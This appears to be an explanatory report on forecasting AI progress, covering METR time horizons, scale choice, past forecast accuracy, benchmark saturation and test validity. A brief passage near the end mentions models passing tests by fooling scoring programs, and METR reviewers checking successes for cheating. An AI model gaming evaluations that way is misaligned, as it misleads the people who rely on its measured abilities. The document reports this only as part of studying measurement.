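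The flexible curve also predicted success better on tasks left out of the fitting. It beat a standard straight-line method on all 12 measures, mostly because its estimates were better for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, many from the GPT-4 era.

The harm to forecasts is limited. The different methods almost agree on the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. Their own estimates of ability α, rescaled to fit METR's axis, produced a chart almost identical to the one METR published. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its figures in minutes are misleading.

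The larger worry is that nobody knows whether f stays straight for tasks longer than about a day. If it flattens again, a small improvement in models could move the horizon from days to weeks, and if it steepens, the horizon could stall while models keep getting better. Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty in other subjects. METR found only a weak relationship between the two on video-understanding tasks.

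### A scale without a natural unit

Gregory Lewis raises a more general objection in his August 2026 post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, which applies to capability indices as well as time horizons. Ability, unlike length, has no unit that everyone can check. In the formula σ(a(θ − b)), a statistician can double every θ and b and halve every a without changing any predicted score. The zero point is also arbitrary, so it means nothing to say that one model has twice the ability of another.

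Stretching the scale unevenly can even change whether progress seems to be speeding up. Suppose the best model's ability in four successive years is 0, 1, 2 and 4. Progress looks twice as fast in the last year as in the years before. But we could rate the same four models 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that progress is steady, and still predict exactly the same test results by changing the curve that links ability to scores.

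*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Part of the evidence was faster progress on Epoch's index, but "twice as fast" has a clear meaning only if equal steps on the index represent equal amounts of progress. METR had other evidence too, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how much the conclusion depends on the index.

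Time horizons partly answer the objection, because an hour of human work means something outside the test. But Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that equal ratios of human time can represent unequal gains in ability. Forecasters can also predict something that doesn't depend on the scale, such as the date when some model will solve half of a named set of tasks. They still need a scale to draw the trend on, though, and a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another. The choice of scale is therefore part of the forecast, and forecasters can test it only by checking which scale would have best predicted later models.

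## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Since 2023, people who forecast AI have predicted benchmark scores a year ahead with moderate accuracy, and have done worse on revenue and public opinion. Several prominent forecasts overestimated how capable coding models would be in 2025 and underestimated how capable they would be in 2026.

### The jump on MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley offered prizes for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters, recruited through the platform Hypermind, expected the best score to be 12.7% by June 2022, but it was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model reached about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions, as Steinhardt (2022) reported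 in *AI forecasting one year in*. Progress was slower than forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, a test of recognising images altered to fool the model.

Hypermind limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain part of the error. But Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety for a prediction without that limit, and the group estimated only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%, even by 2026.

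Nearly all of the gain on MATH came from one model, Minerva, which its developers announced on the forecasts' target date. If they had announced it a day later, the best score on that date would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too high.

The next round of forecasts was more accurate. In June 2023 the best score on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of a forecast Steinhardt had published a year earlier. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile of his forecast. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judged the crowd forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, to be about as good as his own. Hypermind's forecasters did worst because the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

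A strong record in earlier forecasting contests did not help much in predicting AI progress. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in such contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, neither group was pessimistic about technology in general, since both expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than actually occurred. On the 38 questions scored so far, which cover several subjects, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

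### What 421 people expected of 2025

The most informative test so far is a survey that asked 421 people, mostly early-career AI professionals who expected rapid progress, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with the results. Some respondents also gave an 80% range, which should contain the result four times in five.

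| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
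| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts from a crowd of interested people missed by ten points on average. Their root-mean-square error was about 12 points, almost the same as Pimpale and colleagues got in their backtests by fitting a curve that predicts scores directly from release dates.

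The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. The median answer before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high. Combined, the answers were almost exactly right. The 24% was also OpenAI's own figure, while Epoch AI, which measured the final result, scored o3 at no more than about 19%.

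Respondents did much worse on revenue. They were given an outdated starting figure; the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, more than a third below the actual total. They overestimated public concern, expecting about three times as many Americans to name technology as did.

The forecast ranges show the same difference. Across the five benchmarks combined, 81% of the ranges contained the result, almost exactly the expected share, but only 65% did for revenue and public concern. Epoch AI suggests that people had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. This is weak evidence for a general rule, though, because all the respondents were forecasting the same few outcomes in the same year, so one surprise can make many of their forecasts wrong.

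The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, but only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

### Coding forecasts that were too high

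*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, so models made only 2.5 of the 13 points of expected progress. Other forecasters also expected too much progress. In February 2025, ten people answering Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) expected 94.2% by the end of the year, with the middle half of their forecast between 90.5% and 96.9%. The result was about ten points below the bottom of that range.

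Some survey respondents had argued that developers were optimising for this benchmark and that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thinks both points were right and finds the shortfall slightly puzzling. One possible reason is that the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 94% required a single model to solve more than all of them combined.

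Forecasts for a new benchmark, where scores are still near the floor, run a different risk, because a low score may only mean that few people have tried to raise it. A commenter on Steinhardt's 2022 post pointed to LAMBADA as another example besides MATH. The best score on this language benchmark went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many disciplines, also rose a long way, though more slowly. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best score was 8%. A crowd forecast on Metaculus put the best score before 2026 at 56.3%, so by then forecasters had learned to expect a steep rise. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, which account for some of the improvement.

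AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, it divided the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace, so 1 means on schedule. The overall figure was about 0.65, though a plain average of all 15 predictions gives 0.75 and the median is 0.84. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considered less informative about AI's abilities.

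The group graded its own forecasts, and its result for time horizons depends on which forecast it uses for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph it had published, which contained an error. Revenue was one of the scenario's better predictions. It predicted $18 billion a year for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. So the survey's pattern of good benchmark forecasts and poor revenue forecasts does not hold for every forecaster.

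At the start of 2025, Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also thought it plausible that much more reinforcement learning, together with larger training runs, would bring the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt explains that developers scaled up both, but no very large jump followed. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically, so progress had sped up, but by less than the scenario required. Greenblatt gave no probability for reaching eight hours, so the scenario can't be scored as a forecast.

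### Time horizons that grew too fast

The correction turned out to be too large. Greenblatt now predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, that gives about five hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, and even the low end of its wide interval was slightly above the forecast.

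Cotra, who finished third in the 2025 survey, made a similar error. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the estimate in case the recent, faster trend continued.

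By early March Cotra judged this much too conservative. The main reason was the estimate for Opus 4.6, but that number was noisy, so Cotra also considered other evidence. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

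The original forecast covers a narrow range of growth rates, although its range in hours looks wide. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a horizon of 15 hours at the end of 2026 implies a doubling time of about eight months, and 40 hours implies a little over four. METR later estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, just outside that range. Over 13 months, that small difference in the rate raises the horizon from 40 hours to about 60. It may never be possible to score the forecast precisely, because METR has few tasks long enough to measure such horizons.

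A larger panel did no better. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters to predict the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth the panel expected over eight months had already happened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports that the median expert did not expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings beyond the Mythos figure, which would take under a year even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

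### Named tasks and theorems

Forecasts of particular achievements avoid the problems of a scale. In January 2026 Cotra listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives the position in mid-August:

- **Games:** Two models had each beaten a Pokémon game, which Cotra had thought likely. None could match a top player at the newer and harder Slay the Spire 2.
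- **Events:** Whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party was unclear. No agent was close to organising a wedding.
- **Video:** A coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph prompt seemed close. One that could pass for a festival entry did not exist yet, though Cotra would not have been very surprised to see it by December.
- **Game design:** A simple visual novel was probably within reach, but a very good one was not.
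- **Mathematics:** Several systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, including its hardest problem. AI had also produced publishable mathematics, though perhaps not a well-written paper.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. The forecast probabilities look reasonable so far. They implied about four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder ones, and by August the results were roughly on track to match. Cotra also notes that the choice of tasks is biased, because tasks that are easy to specify for a forecast tend to be easier for AI as well.

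The largest surprise was in mathematics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of about 20% for 2030. In September 2026, according to Live Science, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

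The question is still officially open, though, because its rules follow the Clay Mathematics Institute, which accepts a solution only when at least two years have passed since publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland describes giving only 2% for 2027 because of that rule, and 40% for 2030. The 2% forecast will probably score well even though AI solved the problem in 2026.

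### AI models as forecasters

Models that can do original mathematics are not necessarily good at predicting progress. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Six models answered questions about advances that came after their training data ended. On whether a described advance would happen by a given date, the models were right between 45% and 53% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. GPT-5.4 did much better at choosing the method behind an advance from four options, answering 79% correctly.

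When the models had to name a date, they were too late by 5 to 36 months on average. GPT-5.4 was 9.5 months late. Part of this error comes from the design of the test. Every advance in it had happened by March 2026, so a model could guess many years too late but, for recent events, only a few months too early. A forecaster who correctly expected some advances to take five years would look too slow, because the test leaves out advances that take that long. The questions are also very specific, such as whether a certain type of opioid would relieve pain without worsening its effect on breathing. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well a model would predict a benchmark score, since it could do that by extending a published trend.

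### Which forecasts get remembered

The well-known misses are not a random sample of forecasts, so counting them can't show how often forecasters fail. People still discuss the MATH forecast because it was so wrong, and few would have written about it if the result had been 14%. Forecasters also choose which of their own forecasts to revisit, and vague ones are never scored.

A complete series of forecasts gives a fairer picture of accuracy. The annual *State of AI Report* ends with about ten predictions for the following year and grades all of them in the next edition. Of the 69 it graded from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. But the report grades its own predictions, and a hit rate alone doesn't show whether the ranges were too narrow. It also doesn't account for difficulty, since a forecaster who makes only daring predictions and is right half the time may be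 doing very well.

Complete sets of forecasts with stated ranges, such as the 2025 survey, are better evidence on that point, and their benchmark ranges were about right. Most of the ranges that were badly wrong came from 2021 and 2022, from very small groups or from single forecasters extrapolating an exponential trend.

### Forecasts still open

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

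AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts quickly. Early in 2026, Lifland's median date for the full automation of coding alone was in the early 2030s, and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the group's forecasters, was 2029. By spring the group had moved Kokotajlo's date for a similar coding milestone to mid-2028. The November revision rests mainly on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing, from which the group infers that AI has sped progress up by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of the group's own model. Greenblatt also cut the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15% in August 2025, then raised it to just under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Forecasters should respond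 to evidence, but when a year of new data moves a date back and forth by several years, any single forecast should include a wide range.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to turn this forecast into a testable claim, and in it Greenblatt put the chance of its coming true at about 6%.

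## What does benchmark saturation do to a forecast?

Once the best models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, further improvement hardly changes their scores. This leaves a forecaster unsure how good today's best models are, and an error in that starting point carries over into the forecast.

### Lost information near the ceiling

Suppose a model's score on a benchmark follows the logistic curve σ(θ), where θ is its ability. If the best model's ability starts at 0 and rises by one unit a year, the yearly scores are 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Someone who looks only at the scores sees gains of 23, 15, 7 and 3 points and may conclude that progress is slowing down, although ability is rising at a constant rate.

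A forecaster who knows the curve can convert the scores back into ability, but the conversion gets less precise near the top. With n independent questions, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the slope of the curve at that point is p(1 − p). Dividing the error by the slope gives the error in ability:

error in θ = 1 / √(n·p(1 − p))

On a test with 400 questions, the standard error of a model's estimated ability, measured in log-odds, is 0.10 at a score of 50%, 0.23 at 95% and 0.36 at 98%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way. If ability rises by one unit a year, a forecaster can place a model on the trend to within about two months at a score of 50%, but only to within about eight months at 98%. Matching the 50% precision at a score of 98% would take about 5,100 questions.

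### Wrong answer keys

The ceiling on a benchmark score is often below 100% because some questions have wrong answers in the key. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that around 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have scored between 88% and 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results.

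A forecaster who overlooks this will underestimate the models. If 6.5% of the questions are unanswerable, a score of 90% means the model got 96% of the answerable questions right. On the logistic curve, 90% corresponds to an ability of 2.2 and 96% to about 3.2, so assuming a ceiling of 100% underestimates the model's ability by about one unit. The forecaster might also predict a date for a score of 97%, which no model will reach by answering correctly.

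Faulty questions most affect forecasts about very reliable performance. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised needs to know whether the model fails one time in 50 or one time in 1,000, and a test with a ceiling of 98% can't show which. METR notes that with such a ceiling, its method would estimate every model's 99% time horizon as zero. Measuring that horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Even 300 is close to the minimum, because a model that passes all of them could still have a true failure rate of nearly 1%.

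### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest that seems attainable. They call it stagnated if the scores are indistinguishable but still far below that level.

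Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m )

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, and m is the effective number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the actual number, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. S is 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

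Suppose the best model scores 0.95 and the fifth best 0.92 on a test with 400 questions. The effective number is 20, so SE is 0.078, R is 0.39 and S is about 0.86, which counts as high saturation.

That result depends heavily on the effective number. With all 400 questions in the formula, SE falls to 0.017 and S to 0.05, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for all 60 benchmarks, more than 80% moved to a different category, mostly a neighbouring one, but their order stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.92). So the study is better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

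The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near the ceiling. If the top five models scored between 0.42 and 0.45 on the same 400 questions, S would be 0.96, higher than in the first example. A forecaster should treat these cases differently, because at 45% a new training method could still raise scores and make the benchmark informative again, as has happened with earlier benchmarks, but at 95% there is little room left to improve.

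Akhtar and colleagues also looked for properties that protect a benchmark from saturation. Age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This difference alone is not statistically significant, but age still mattered in a statistical model that accounted for other properties. The effect of size is partly built in, because the formula for S includes the number of questions, but larger tests do separate similar models better.

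Benchmarks that require open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with a fixed set of options. Keeping the test questions private, another common safeguard, did not seem to help either, but the evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

### How saturation widened a time horizon

METR's time horizon has no maximum, so saturation makes the estimate uncertain instead of capping it. The estimate of a 50% horizon depends mostly on tasks that the model fails about half the time, because by the formula above, a task with a 50% chance of success provides about five times as much information as one with a 95% chance. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, few such tasks remain, so the lower bound on its horizon is still fairly clear but the upper bound is almost unknown.

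This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12. The hardest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, so the top of the interval is more than twice as long as any task the model attempted. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to eight or 20. METR also found that leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowers the model's horizon by 40% but hardly changes most other models' horizons.

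Suppose a forecaster wants to know when models will reach a horizon of 100 hours. That takes 0.6 doublings if the current model's horizon is 66 hours, and 4.2 if it is 5.3 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, the wait is four to 30 months. With METR's later estimate of 3.6 months, it is two to 15 months. In this example, uncertainty about the current model's horizon matters more than the choice between the two growth rates.

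Comparisons between models are more reliable than the wide intervals suggest. In a reply to the post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR agreed that it had too few long tasks but argued that the differences between models are generally significant, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and all the models are tested on the same ones.

Longer tasks do narrow the interval. The January revision described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers its work from December to February, described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

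The revision also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised those for recent models such as GPT-5. This increases the implied growth in horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A forecaster who sees faster growth after such a revision can't immediately tell how much of it comes from the models.

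In April, Lee could not say whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. Newsroom America reported that METR's November update added tasks far longer than those in the original suite. The update still found a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the acceleration was probably not just a product of the old suite's limits.

When a large benchmark suite no longer separates the best models, evaluators have less evidence to rely on. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which involves training a small language model quickly. That may be enough to identify the better model, but it gives a forecaster little to extrapolate from.

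### What longer tasks cost

METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation a single human attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. One attempt is rarely enough, because people work at different speeds and some fail. Thirty such tasks with three attempts each would cost at least $720,000, not counting the work of designing and checking the tasks. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to quit their jobs to work on one task for weeks.

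METR runs a model on each task six times, and its reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and longer tasks are likely to make it slower.

Money may not solve the problem, because very long tasks may measure something different from short ones. Cotra argues that few projects are month-long tasks in the way that fixing one bug is an hour-long task. A team can divide a month of programming into pieces and work on them in parallel. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, but a large software project may partly be a collection of shorter tasks. In that case, once models can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them might make progress on a project of any size, and longer horizons would mean little. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project precisely enough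 could itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues suggests measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

Short tasks can also be expensive to produce. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, set up its own game studio for the latest version. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the studio wrote a custom game engine, reviewed each idea before building it, and ran automated players for up to a million steps to make sure nobody could win by luck. About 500 members of the public then tested the games for $115 per 90-minute session plus $5 per completed game. The benchmark came out in March 2026, and by September a model had scored 99.9% in one setup.

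### A new benchmark starts at the floor

When developers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, forecasters lose the past scores they need to estimate a trend. At first, the new benchmark is also a poor way to compare models. In May 2025, seven AI systems that had scored between 17% and 56% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark all scored between 0.9% and 3.0% on the second. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), scores below 5% are mostly noise. A forecaster can connect old and new benchmarks with a capability index, but if the same models score 98% on one and 2% on the other, neither score measures their ability well.

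Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose from the bottom of the scale to the top in about half a year. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. The November results in the table are ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

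| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best available | Under 1% | No result |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No comparable result |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The setups differ in what the model can remember. In July, the standard setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, which are separate from those in the table. OpenAI argues that this is how people use its models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the standard setup as the same minimal test for every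 developer's models. ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups.

A forecaster has to compare scores from the same setup. Comparing 7.8% in July with 99.9% in September mixes the effects of a better model and a better memory. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made a similar point about the gap between Astra's two scores.

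The choice of setup also determines whether the benchmark is saturated. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model works through a problem before acting. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted setup, where the benchmark could hardly distinguish the model reasoning at length from the same model with reasoning turned off.

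Designers also choose new tasks because current models fail them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says an important characteristic of ARC-AGI tasks is that they stay hard for AI but easy for people, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap measured by the series a moving target. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it makes the first scores a poor guide to models' general ability. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A very low score on a new benchmark may therefore reflect a narrow weakness that developers can fix quickly, perhaps by changing a setting.

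Comparisons with people also need care, because the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that people could complete every game, not that they would score 100%. The score also counts wasted actions, so OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

Other difficult replacements have saturated just as fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. One model release can therefore saturate several benchmarks at once. Akhtar and colleagues recommend updating benchmarks regularly and deciding in advance when to retire them. Keeping some old tasks in each new version, and running the same models on the old and new versions, would help forecasters separate a change in the test from a change in the models.

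### When a full score is good news

A saturated benchmark may mean that models have mastered the task. If the test is valid and its questions cover the ability well, scores near the ceiling show that models have that ability. Someone who predicted in 2024 that a model would learn unfamiliar puzzle games as efficiently as people do can check that forecast against the ARC-AGI-3 results. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Akhtar and colleagues treat saturation as neutral, and see a problem only when a high score hides weaknesses.

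An evaluator can find out which has happened by examining the remaining errors. If most of them come from faulty questions, the models have probably mastered the material in the test. But the test may cover less than its name suggests, and the score may also be inflated, as OpenAI concluded about SWE-bench Verified after finding faulty tests and signs that models had trained on related code. If the errors are concentrated in one kind of question, a new test of such questions may still separate the models.

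A finer measure can also keep a saturated benchmark useful. Once the score on ARC-AGI-3 has reached 100%, a later model could still use even fewer actions than Astra, so a forecaster could track the number of actions instead. But this would only measure efficiency at the same kind of game. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not regard Astra's result as proof of artificial general intelligence.

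## How can a model pass a test without the ability it is meant to show?

A model can pass a test because it saw the questions during training, practised on very similar ones or fooled the scoring program, or because its developer published only the best of many results. Even without these problems, a score may show less about a model than the same score would about a person. A forecaster may not notice these problems because they let scores keep rising, whereas saturation is visible when the best scores get stuck near the ceiling.

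### Why exams work for people

An exam tests only a small part of the ability it is supposed to certify. The Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, has 200 multiple-choice questions and eight written exercises. It doesn't test whether a candidate can interview a client or notice that a contract is missing a page. It is still useful because people who have one legal skill tend to have others. Someone who can apply contract law to an invented dispute has usually read a lot of law and learned to reason about it, so they can probably do many related, untested things.

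A language model has learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it may remember a close match for a question that a person would have to work out. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, points out that the exam is closed-book for people but in effect open-book for GPT-4.

Ruan and colleagues found that models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated, so a model that beats another on one test will usually beat it on others. This doesn't mean that a model with a passing score has the untested skills of a person with the same score.

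Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop giving models human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number although the robot has no pulse. Psychologists design a test for a particular population, and they usually describe a person's answer to question i as

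X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i

Here ξ is the trait, such as extraversion, α_i is a baseline for the question, λ_i is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and ε_i is everything else that affects the answer. Psychologists estimate α_i and λ_i from the answers of a sample of people. A test has measurement invariance between two groups if members with the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers in both groups. Without measurement invariance, the same score can mean different things in the two groups.

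A model can appear to have a normal human personality by picking the same option for every question on a personality test. These tests include pairs of questions worded in opposite directions, so the model's answers average out near the middle of the scale, where human averages also fall.

A practical reply to this argument is that an employer only needs to know whether a model's score predicts how well it will do the job, not whether the model has the same trait as a person. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparisons with people can be informative. But the evidence that a score predicts a model's job performance has to come from models, because evidence from people may not apply to them.

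### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Martínez could find no source for that percentile in OpenAI's technical report. The score is close to the 90th percentile on charts for the February exam in Illinois, but most people who take the February exam have already failed the July exam. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups, partly by assuming that human scores follow a bell curve.

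| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's summary gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th for the whole exam among people who passed, but both are far below the 90th. Martínez also questions how the written part was graded, so the percentiles for that part are the least certain.

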